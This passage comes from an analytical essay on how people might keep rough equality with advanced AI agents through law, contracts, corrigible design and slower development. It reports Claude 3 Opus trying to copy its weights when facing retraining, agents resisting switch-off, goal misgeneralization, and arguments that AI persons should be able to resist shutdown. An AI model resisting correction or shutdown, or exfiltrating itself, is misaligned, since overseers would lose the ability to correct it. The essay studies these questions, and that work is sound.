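Those courts would deter cheating only if they were strong enough to take away what the agent gained by it. If the agent used the town's water and refused to pay, officials would have to freeze its accounts or seize its computers. Once it could stop them, it would again gain 5 by cheating. It might still keep its contracts to avoid losing future trade with the town, but this reason, like the others based on repeated dealings, lasts only while it wants that trade.

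Salib and Goldstein accept that law can do little about an agent that could reliably overpower humanity, and they limit their argument to moderately powerful ones. They also accept that trade would fail if people and the agent needed the same scarce resource, such as energy.

But they think war would attract only an extremely powerful agent, one that could win with almost no losses and too quickly for people to destroy the resources it wanted. In their example, war destroys a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both prefer any peace that gives them more.

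The same reasoning shows how unequal a peace could be. Suppose the agent has a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources. By fighting, the agent can expect about 94 per cent of the original resources and people about 5 per cent. Both still prefer some peaceful divisions to war, but in all of them people get less than 6 per cent. A legal order could therefore prevent war despite a large difference in power without giving people what an impartialist would call a fair share.

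### Whether property would make the agent too strong

An agent with property could buy more computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that whether it would go to war depends on whether winning would bring it more than continued trade, not only on whether it could win. They would have courts recognise its contracts and property only if it did not use its wealth to become better able to harm people. They would also deny it rights to improve itself, to copy itself without oversight, and to keep its workings private. They conclude that where contract and property rights affect the risk of conflict, they are much more likely to reduce it than to increase it.

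This is less convincing if the agent uses its money to become independent. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, an unfinished draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, reworks the game with an AI company in place of humanity. At first the agent depends on the company for computers, maintenance and money. Its payoff is 4,000 if they live in peace and 1,500 if it attacks a peaceful company. Later, when it has other partners and can maintain itself, the payoff for peace is still 4,000, but the payoff for attacking rises to 5,000. The agent now does better by attacking, whatever the company does, and the company, foreseeing this, attacks too.

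The agent in this example may have kept every contract in the meantime. It could have used the proceeds to buy a power station, which might do more than a weapon would to end its need for people. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein's conditions would have to restrict ordinary investments as well as dangerous ones. Officials would have to judge whether an agent was buying a factory to serve its customers or to replace its suppliers.

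The draft also suggests that a little trade may not be enough. In a version with moderate economic ties between people and the agent, the agent gets 3,500 from peace and 4,000 from attacking peaceful people, so both sides attack. In a version with deep ties, it gets 4,000 from peace and 3,000 from attacking, because it would lose workers and equipment it needs. Peace then becomes an equilibrium, though mutual attack is also still one.

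In the version with deep ties, attacking is the best choice for people only if they think the chance of an attack by the agent is above 80 per cent, and for the agent only if it thinks the chance of an attack by people is above two-thirds. Each side could therefore be very suspicious of the other and still do best to keep the peace. The draft takes similar figures in another game to mean that rational players would lean towards conflict, but such figures suggest the opposite.

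To preserve the ties, the draft proposes "managed integration". The state would give the agent more computing power in stages, and perhaps 15 per cent of the seats in the legislature. It would also have data centres built so that people had to maintain them by hand. The agent would make itself so useful that people would lose a great deal by removing it. In the draft's game, this arrangement gives each side a payoff of 4,800, more than any other outcome. By the draft's own figures, mutual attack, which gives each side 500, is also an equilibrium, because neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. The draft is therefore wrong to call managed integration the only equilibrium in which neither side randomises.

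This proposal protects mutual dependence more directly than property rights do. The draft acknowledges that this protection would last only until the agent could design robots good enough to replace human manual labor. The state would have to prevent the agent from designing such robots while giving it more and more of the means to do so.

### The synthetic social contract

Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that people should offer advanced agents a broader settlement. She says that present methods of control amount to telling an agent to share people's values or be destroyed, which gives an agent with its own goals reason to pretend to share those values until it can escape.

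She cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus learned that Anthropic, its maker, was training it towards new objectives that conflicted with its values. In one setting, when it had the opportunity, it tried to copy its own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) 35 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent when it had no information about the new training. The experiment shows that the prospect of retraining can lead a model to resist. It is not evidence for her claim that control must always fail, nor is it evidence that the model would have treated people well if left alone.

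Under her "synthetic social contract", agents would have at least two rights. Deleting an agent would be a crime, and each agent would own its weights and the computing resources it needed to exist, which nobody could take away. Agents would also pay taxes and be legally liable for their actions. People would extend the rights gradually as each side came to trust the other.

Sekatskaya asks why a superhuman agent would keep the contract once it was secure, and gives several reasons. It might have come to care about people, and it would probably have richer aims than making paperclips because it had learned from human culture. Other agents would help to stop any that tried to seize power. A war would also endanger the factories and power grids the agent relied on.

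If the agent cared about people, the town would be safe with or without a contract. The contract might encourage such care by removing a source of hostility, but Sekatskaya gives little evidence that it would. Her other reasons would not hold for a single dominant agent that no longer needed people.

The contract would protect the agent against people better than it protected people against the agent. People's ability to switch off a dangerous system now helps keep power roughly equal, and the contract would make using that ability a crime. Sekatskaya thinks this ability is the main reason an agent would try to take over. But an agent that wanted the river to cool its computers would still want the river after people had promised never to delete the agent, and people would have given up one of their best means of stopping it. She claims only that the contract is more likely to bring peace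 than permanent control is.

Sekatskaya also disagrees with Salib and Goldstein about which rights artificial agents should have. She wants a ban on deletion, which resembles the protections that Salib and Goldstein think people could not credibly promise to keep. She also wants agents to be free to modify themselves, because she thinks they could not otherwise be free agents or keep human-friendly values by choice. Salib and Goldstein would deny them a right to self-improvement because a sudden gain in ability could make an attack worthwhile. Sekatskaya would judge agents as democracies judge citizens, by whether they obey the law and not by what goes on inside them. Salib and Goldstein fear that an agent could use this privacy to develop dangerous abilities.

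Their caution seems right as long as people cannot tell which agents to trust. A citizen with secret plans can rarely overpower the state alone, so a democracy can let him keep his thoughts private. Copying also creates a problem for Sekatskaya. If every copy of an agent had a right to exist and to own the computers it ran on, one agent could create a million rights-holders in a day, each with a claim to electricity. She leaves the treatment of copies to public debate, but legislators would need a rule before they could safely grant these rights.

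### The dispute over legal personality

These proposals would make some artificial agents legal persons, able to hold rights and duties in their own names, as companies do. A legislature could therefore let an agent own property without deciding whether it is a moral agent.

A legal person need not have every right a citizen has. Salib and Goldstein note that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who cannot vote in federal elections. They take no firm position on political rights for AI. Without such rights, AI agents might fear that future governments would tax away their property, but with them, the agents could also take public money from people.

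In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to examine whether the most advanced autonomous robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. Utah, by contrast, barred its public bodies in 2024 from recognising an artificial intelligence as a legal person.

Companies might use the new legal persons to avoid liability. A company could set up a risky agent as a separate legal person with little money of its own. If the agent then ruined the river, the town might win its lawsuit but find that the agent had no money to pay. The law could require agents to carry insurance and keep their makers liable as well. These rules would remove much of the company's protection, but like the rest of private law, they depend on a court that can enforce its rulings against the agent or its makers.

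Sekatskaya compares owners who would resist agents' claims to slave-owners who called enslaved people their property. The comparison holds only if artificial agents are persons whom an owner can wrong, in which case they might be owed even a right that is burdensome to grant. Salib and Goldstein's argument does not need this premise, since they recommend rights for their effect on behaviour. But their argument gives no reason to respect an agent's rights once doing so stops making people safer.

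The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) raises a different problem. Artificial agents may be subjects of law, who obey or break it, and users of law, who sign contracts and bring lawsuits. They may also become makers of law by helping to write statutes or decide cases.

An agent could gain an advantage just by using the law well. It might file thousands of competent motions against a town that could afford one lawyer. If agents also made law, they could weaken the institutions meant to restrain them. Suppose the agent that wants the river has drafted the water code, and the judge relies on a copy of the same system to summarise the evidence. The town could still sue, but the court would no longer be independent.

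A state could require human judges and separate technical advisers in any case where an artificial agent was a party. This would protect people's ability to hold agents accountable, but decisions would be slower and perhaps less accurate. It would fail if the evidence became too difficult for any human judge to assess, the problem Rost identified in his account of comparable minds.

### Agreements made before anyone knows who will hold power

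The parties might agree more easily before any of them becomes dominant. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse compare a guaranteed 20 per cent of all resources with a 20 per cent chance of getting everything. The expected amount is the same, but most people would prefer the guarantee, because the first fifth would satisfy their most important wants and the rest would add much less.

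If five countries each had an equal chance of controlling the first superhuman agent, they could all gain by agreeing in advance that the winner would share everything equally. Suppose that the value of resources to each country rises with the square root of the amount it has, and that having everything is worth 1. A guaranteed 20 per cent is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20 per cent chance of having everything is worth only 0.2. Each country would accept a guaranteed share as low as 4 per cent in place of that chance.

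The agreement resembles a choice behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, except that here the ignorance is real. It is also less impartial, because the five countries know they are in the race and a small town knows it has no chance of winning. The town has nothing to bargain with, so it will get a share only if one of the countries insists on it.

Some parties would also value the gamble more highly. An agent that wanted as many digits of pi as possible might find each additional computer as useful as the last. It would then be indifferent between a guaranteed fifth and a one-in-five chance of everything, and would sign only if the agreement also saved it something, such as the resources it would lose in a war. As one party pulls ahead, its chance of winning rises and the guarantee becomes less attractive. The best time to reach such an agreement is therefore early, when several parties still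 think they might lose.

After the race, the winner must decide whether to keep its promise. In the example, it gets 0.45 by sharing and 1 by keeping everything. Its fear of losing was a good reason to sign, but that reason no longer applies once it has won.

The parties would therefore have to make betrayal difficult before anyone won. They could put essential chip factories under joint control, or let each country's inspectors monitor the other countries' computers. These measures protect rough equality by keeping any party from getting far enough ahead to ignore the others. The parties could also require developers to build the agreement into the agents, so that an agent would refuse to help its owner seize everything. The losers would then rely on the agent's conduct instead of the winner's honesty, so they would have to know how the agent would behave when nobody could correct it.

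### The rules in force in late 2026

The laws now in force are much more modest, and they bind companies, not AI agents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand information from a model's provider, test the model, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 also places its duties on developers.

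In the White House accord of September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If an auditor found a danger that a company had missed or hidden, and the company ignored the auditor, the accord would give the public no legal remedy.

Such rules help preserve rough equality between the public and the companies that build AI. The European rules have legal force, and the Commission can punish a company that refuses to cooperate. They also give companies a reason to find out what a system can do before releasing it. But the rules restrain an agent only through its maker. If an agent escaped its maker's control, the Commission could still order the company to withdraw it, but the company might be unable to comply.

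## Safeguards in the design of the agent and the pace of its development

To find safeguards that would work before an agent could escape, many researchers look at how developers design agents and how quickly they make them more capable. In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, Arvan (2022) argues that if an agent were enough like a person, safeguards would have to stop people and the agent from dominating each other.

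### Two sides that could each dominate the other

Arvan considers three kinds of machine that developers might build in the hope of moral behavior. The first would follow moral rules without understanding them as people do. Arvan expects it to behave inhumanely, because a fixed definition of a word like "suffering" misses most of what people mean by it. For example, a machine told to ignore any preference for causing distress might free every prisoner and stop parents from sending children to their rooms. The second would reason like a person but lack human faults such as selfishness. But people disagree about what a better human being would be like, so some would see this machine as a saint and others as a dangerous zealot. The remaining option is a machine with a human moral psychology, including its faults.

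Such a machine would probably have experiences and interests, and Arvan thinks it would deserve much the same treatment as a human being. It would also face human temptations, so if it were far stronger than people, it might take over their governments or exterminate them. If people protected themselves with a kill switch, they could harm the machine while it could not harm them, and he expects they would abuse this power. He calls the task of preventing both kinds of abuse the New Control Problem.

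Arvan thinks that solving the problem of compliance requires the circumstances of justice, which include rough equality. These circumstances do not guarantee justice, since every existing society is unjust in some ways. But tyrants usually fall in the end, and he thinks this is because no human being is vastly more capable than the rest. Without rough equality, it may be impossible to give the stronger side a reason not to enslave or destroy the weaker. The stronger side might even attack just to prevent the weaker from overtaking it. His argument is about whether the stronger side would act justly, and he does not doubt that the weaker side would be entitled to better treatment.

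He considers four remedies and has doubts about each:

- People and machines could both receive implants that made them treat each other fairly. But correcting one moral fault may make another worse, and people would probably refuse the implants. Forcing them on people would be very controversial, and machines might have the same right to refuse.
- Developers could limit how intelligent the machines become, or confine them. Arvan asks whether society may justly decide what abilities another person can have.
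- People could enhance their own abilities to keep up. He expects this to start an arms race between people and machines.
- People could keep the machines under mass surveillance, but it is unclear whether it is just to treat persons this way.

The doubts about limits and surveillance matter only if the machines are persons. Even then, withholding an ability from a future machine seems less objectionable than removing it from an existing one. The difficulty with enhancing people is practical, since a machine can add computers much faster than a person can improve a brain. Limits on capability therefore seem the most promising of the four safeguards, if people can agree on and enforce them.

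Arvan's pessimism also depends on the machine having human motives. An agent that felt no temptation to dominate might treat people justly without an incentive. Several technical proposals aim to produce such an agent, or to get much of the benefit of AI without building any agent.

### Systems that predict but do not act

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. One part would produce theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If officials asked whether diverting a river would leave a town short of water by August, the system might put the probability at 97 per cent and give its reasons. Its training would reward accurate explanations, regardless of what happened to the river afterwards.

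A prediction can still influence events, as an election forecast may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no effect. It would then be unable to make its forecasts come true by announcing them.

Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for an agent. When the agent proposed an action, such as opening the pumps on the river, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm. It would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit that people had set. The limit would have to cover whole plans as well as single steps. If an agent took a thousand actions, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent.

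Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computing power brings the predictor closer to it. This is a theoretical argument within a research plan, and they have not yet confirmed it on a powerful working system.

If people built only predictors like this, they would preserve rough equality with machines by never creating a superhuman agent. But they would give up whatever only agents can do, and a rival who did build agents might gain an advantage. Someone could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which step would produce the most digits of pi and having a simple program carry out each answer. The design also would not protect people from one another. A company with a far better predictor than everyone else's could use it to outmanoeuvre the town in court,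 in the market and in elections.

### Agents that accept correction

Other researchers accept that companies will build agents, and they try to make those agents corrigible, so that the people responsible for them can correct, retrain or switch them off. Nate Soares and colleagues described the difficulties in 2015. Suppose an agent values finishing its calculation at 10 and being switched off at 0. If it expects a 50% chance that people will press the switch, it would give up as much as 5 units of value to disable it.

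Developers could try to remove this motive by also giving the agent 10 if people switch it off. It would then be indifferent to being switched off. But the amount has to be exact. If it were 12, the agent would gain by provoking people into pressing the switch, and if it were 8, the agent would still have reason to resist. Even with the right amount, the agent would have no reason to repair a broken switch, or to build one into any new agents it created.

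The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested a different approach. As Arvan describes it, the agent would aim only to satisfy human preferences, but it would be uncertain what they were and would have to learn them from what people do. This uncertainty can give the agent a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that diverting the river would benefit people by 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it would harm them by 20. If it goes ahead without asking, it expects a loss of 2. If it proposes the diversion and people stop it if it would be harmful, it expects a gain of 6.

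The agent has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. If it were 99 per cent sure that the diversion was good, it would expect 9.7 from going ahead and 9.9 from asking. It would then do better to ignore people if they wrongly stopped more than about 2 per cent of good diversions. A superhuman agent might often be this confident and often be right about human error. Arvan also doubts that the agent could infer people's wants from their behaviour, since history is full of wars and of people trying to prevent them.

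Some developers now write corrigibility into the documents that guide their models' training. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give priority, during the present period of AI development, to not undermining human oversight, even over its other ethical judgements. Claude may refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage or escape to avoid correction. These instructions describe what the company wants, but only tests can establish whether they have worked, since Claude 3 Opus sometimes tried to copy its weights when it faced retraining.

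Corrigibility helps keep an agent answerable, but only to whoever has authority to correct it. A perfectly obedient agent would take the river if its owner ordered it to, and the town might then be as helpless against the owner as it would have been against an independent agent. Corrigibility would protect the town only if courts had some control over the agent or its owner.

### Training an agent to be fair

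Developers could instead try to give the agent a motive of fairness, so that it would refuse the owner's order. In a method called Constitutional AI, a model answers a question, criticises its answer using written principles, and revises it. Developers train the model on the revised answers. An AI then compares further answers with the principles, and developers use its judgements for more training.

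This may teach the model something other than fairness. Bengio and colleagues describe "goal misgeneralization", in which a system learns a goal that produces good behaviour in training but not after release. For example, an agent might learn to leave rivers alone only when someone is likely to object. It would behave well in training, where someone always objects, but after release it would take the river from a town that it could silence.

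Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest that a model could work out what is fair by estimating what all the affected parties would agree to if they could negotiate with full information and unlimited time. Because a full negotiation is usually too slow, the model would choose among faster methods. It could follow a rule, reuse the outcome of a similar case, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or simulate a negotiation. For new problems that affect many people, it might have to bring actual people together to bargain.

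Levine and colleagues express the choice as a formula. The model should pick the method that gives the highest expected value of

(Δu<sub>1</sub> × Δu<sub>2</sub> × … × Δu<sub>N</sub>) − C,

where each Δu is what one party gains compared with not cooperating, and C is the cost of using the method. The product is Nash's bargaining solution again. Suppose following a rule costs 1 and leads to an arrangement worth 20, while simulating a negotiation costs 15 and leads to one worth 24. The model should follow the rule, for a net value of 19 rather than 9. If the stakes were ten times as high, it should simulate the negotiation, for a net value of 225 rather than 199.

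They tested whether language models could reason this way on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In half of them, a common rule and a simulated negotiation gave the same answer. In the other half, everyone would benefit if the agent broke the rule, for instance by opening the protected file of a research partner whom nobody could reach. Models told to follow rules did well on the first half and badly on the second. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose a method for each case fell between these two in accuracy and effort.

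The experiment shows that models can use these methods when someone tells them to. Levine and colleagues wrote the cases themselves and treated the contractualist answer as correct. The experiment does not show that a model would choose a fair answer when an unfair one served its own goal.

A superhuman agent could also misuse a simulated negotiation. It might conclude that the townspeople would agree to lose their river in return for new houses elsewhere, and then start the pumps without asking them. Even if the simulation were accurate, the townspeople would have had no chance to refuse. Levine and colleagues do not intend simulation to replace real consultation in every case, and an agent that followed their proposal properly would have to ask the town about something so important.

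Another difficulty is deciding what counts as not cooperating. Suppose the river is worth 100 to the town and 30 to the agent. If the agent will seize the river unless they agree, the town starts with 0 and the agent with 30. Both could do better if the town kept the river and paid the agent. That would create a gain of 70, which Nash's solution splits equally, so the town ends up with 35 and the agent with 65, all of it paid by the town for its own water. If they start instead from the town's present use of the river, the agent can't offer enough to compensate the town for giving it up, and the town keeps its water without paying.

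Levine and colleagues can rule out the first starting point because they require agreements to be free of coercion. They also allow other versions of contractualism, including Scanlon's. Developers would have to train the agent on an impartialist idea of a fair starting point, because an agent that merely bargained well could make the town pay tribute.

### Living by a stronger party's good character

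Even an agent with excellent motives might dominate people in Pettit's sense. His example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The master could change his mind at any time, so the slave has to watch his moods and try to keep him pleased. Pettit thinks free people should be able to look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Townspeople who kept their river only because a powerful agent was kind could hardly face that agent in this way.

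Conitzer, a computer scientist, imagines humans whose aims have become aligned with the needs of ants and who work hard at tasks that support the colonies. When ants begin to die in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans do not know what to do, or even whether they ought to respond. They carry on with their tasks and are not especially troubled. Nobody wishes the ants harm, but the ants cannot explain what is wrong or demand that the humans act differently. People who depended on a superhuman agent could speak to it, but they might be just as unable to change what it does.

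One reply is that a reliable disposition, which anyone can test, is more than goodwill. The slave cannot inspect his master's character, and a master who has been kind for years may stop being kind on a bad day. Developers could publish the principles on which they trained an agent and let outside experts test it in thousands of situations where it could gain by cheating. If it respected the town's claim in all of them, the townspeople would have almost no reason to flatter it.

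This answers the worry about moods, but Pettit is chiefly concerned with who controls the stronger party's power. A master who sincerely swore never to beat his slave would still be his master. So the reply works best if the townspeople have some control over the agent's disposition. If they helped write its principles, chose some of the experts who tested it, and could have a court order its retraining, its restraint would depend partly on them. If only its maker could retrain it, the townspeople would depend on the maker. If nobody could, they would depend on how well the maker had done its work years before.

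Developers cannot make an agent's disposition both completely fixed and fully correctable. If nobody could retrain the agent, a corrupt owner could not corrupt it through retraining, but people also could not correct a mistake in its idea of fairness. If retraining were easy, an owner who found the agent's fairness inconvenient might remove it. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any important change would reduce both dangers. Those bodies would need to remain able to enforce their decisions, which becomes harder as the agent gains power.

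### Slowing development

None of these designs is ready for a superhuman agent. Slower development would give researchers more time to test them while people can still switch systems off. It would also give states time to appoint the inspectors and set up the courts that the designs need. It would therefore protect rough equality for a while, between people and machines and between the public and AI companies.

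In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed an early scheme for this. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause some of their work whenever a model failed. Other developers would then pause similar work, and all would resume only after putting adequate safeguards in place.

Leading AI companies took up the idea of pacing development in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for the ability to pace development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

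On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and described Anthropic's steps so far. The company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It was also testing a rule that for 14 days after training, a model more advanced than its predecessors may not help make the next one more capable. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei thinks that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend, and to let the authorities block training that does not meet safety standards.

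A wait like this could slow progress considerably if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors. If they could produce a new generation every four months, a two-month wait would reduce the pace from three generations a year to two, unless developers could use the wait to prepare in other ways. But the final agent would be just as powerful. A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to Arvan's limits on capability. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that they want flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

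Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, describes Jakub Pachocki's proposal to limit AI development using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A lower score means better prediction, and companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could monitor their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its newest models. Nobody has yet named a score for the limit or signed a binding agreement. Better reasoning techniques can also make a model more capable without changing its score, and the score does not measure how many bank accounts or power stations an agent controls.

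Meanwhile, companies have continued to release new models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI released version 6.2 of its Astra and Sol models in late November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google had released four new Gemini models since mid-October, while Anthropic had paused general releases until it could detect misuse better. So far, the slowdown consists mostly of decisions that companies have made individually and can reverse.

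The most common objection to slowing down is that Chinese companies would overtake American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If American companies held back new models for six months longer, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it. These are estimates of how companies would respond to policies that nobody has tried. Even if they are right, a Chinese agent would be as dangerous to a town as an American one, so lasting protection would need an agreement between the two countries and a way to check that both kept it.

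Another objection is that Amodei does not say how to control the officials who could shut AI systems down. Freedom Bunker quotes this complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who also expects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow will keep new rivals out. Both dangers are real, since a slowdown that left one company or ministry in control of the best systems would protect people from the machines but expose them to abuse by whoever controlled them. Court review, published reasons for decisions and independent inspectors would help. People already know how to restrain officials in these ways, at least imperfectly, but have no comparable experience restraining superhuman agents.

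Slower AI development might also postpone cures for diseases. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People who expect AI to improve gradually may think a delay is not worth that harm. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz attributes much of the disagreement about pacing to different expectations about how fast AI will improve. Institutions can probably develop in time without a pause if a superhuman agent is decades away, but probably not if it may arrive within a few years. The European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021, more than five years before it could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Six weeks is very little time by comparison, though it may be enough to correct a fault in a particular model.

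### If the agent is a person

Many of these safeguards could also wrong the agent, if it were a person. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that two beings can deserve different treatment only if they differ in some relevant way. They think that only psychological and social differences are relevant. An artificial being could in principle resemble humans in all these respects, and it would then deserve similar moral consideration.

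Its makers could not reply that it owes its existence to them. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot with a human-like mind that costs 10 dollars a month to maintain. Its owner decides to shut it down and spend the money on a magazine. They compare him to parents who painlessly kill their nine-year-old because they would rather buy a boat, and who defend themselves by saying that the child had a happy life. Creating someone gives the creator extra duties, especially when the creator also chose what that person would be like.

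Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that nobody should make an AI person safe and aligned in the strong sense of always protecting human interests and adopting human goals. He thinks a person should be able to question the values its makers gave it and to rebel if they oppress it, and an AI designed this way could do neither. His example is Klara, a robot in a novel by Kazuo Ishiguro, who is devoted to a human girl and wants nothing for herself. Klara is happy, but Schwitzgebel thinks it would be terribly wrong to make her, because her makers have left her unable to see that she matters as much as the girl does.

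An AI person could still do useful work. Schwitzgebel describes a man who has cleaned a student cafeteria since the 1980s because he likes the job and the conversations, and who spends his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. A robot with self-respect could choose a similar life. But it would leave if its employer treated it badly, and it would not die to spare someone a 5 per cent risk of death.

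This argument is a stronger objection to making an AI person corrigible than to making it fair. A corrigible AI person would have to accept shutdown for any reason, while Schwitzgebel thinks it should be inclined to resist, and even to use force in extreme cases. Teaching it to be fair seems no worse than teaching a child to be fair, provided that it can later question what it has learned. A fair AI person could insist on its own rights and still leave the town its river. But its makers could not guarantee that it would remain fair, just as parents cannot guarantee that a child will.

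People accept this uncertainty about children because a child who grows up to be cruel is only one human being among many. The same freedom would be much more dangerous in a being that could overpower everyone. Schwitzgebel allows exceptions to his rule, such as creating one safe and aligned superintelligent person if humanity could not survive otherwise. His argument is therefore strongest for artificial persons of roughly human ability, and it gives people a strong reason not to create superhuman ones.

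Pruss (2026) goes further and opposes creating any digital person. He argues that people make artefacts for their own purposes, so making a person as an artefact treats that person merely as a means. He thinks this holds even if the makers' purpose is for the AI to live freely, because they have no right to impose a purpose on someone else's life. The argument may also imply that many parents act wrongly, since parents often have children for a reason, such as wanting a companion for an older child. Pruss can reply that, unlike parents, the makers of an AI person would design its basic aims.

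Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that the Center for AI Safety has published a paper calling for "neutralization", the removal of whatever might give an AI a claim to rights. He objects that this would make systems less capable and less well aligned and would set them against people, and he would prefer that nobody build such systems. Schwitzgebel does not object to making safe and aligned machines that are known not to be persons. But he does not expect anyone to settle within 20 years which machines are conscious, so developers may be unable to tell whether they have made such a machine. He recommends that they make a system safe and aligned only if they know it lacks human-like moral standing.

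If developers followed this advice strictly, they could not give a system of doubtful moral status the safeguards people would most want. They would have to build something simpler or wait until they understood the system better. A predictor like Scientist AI might be an easier case because it would have no goals to frustrate, though that would not prove it has no experiences. A kill switch, constant surveillance or forced retraining could wrong an artificial person who already exists, but delaying the creation of such a person would not wrong them.
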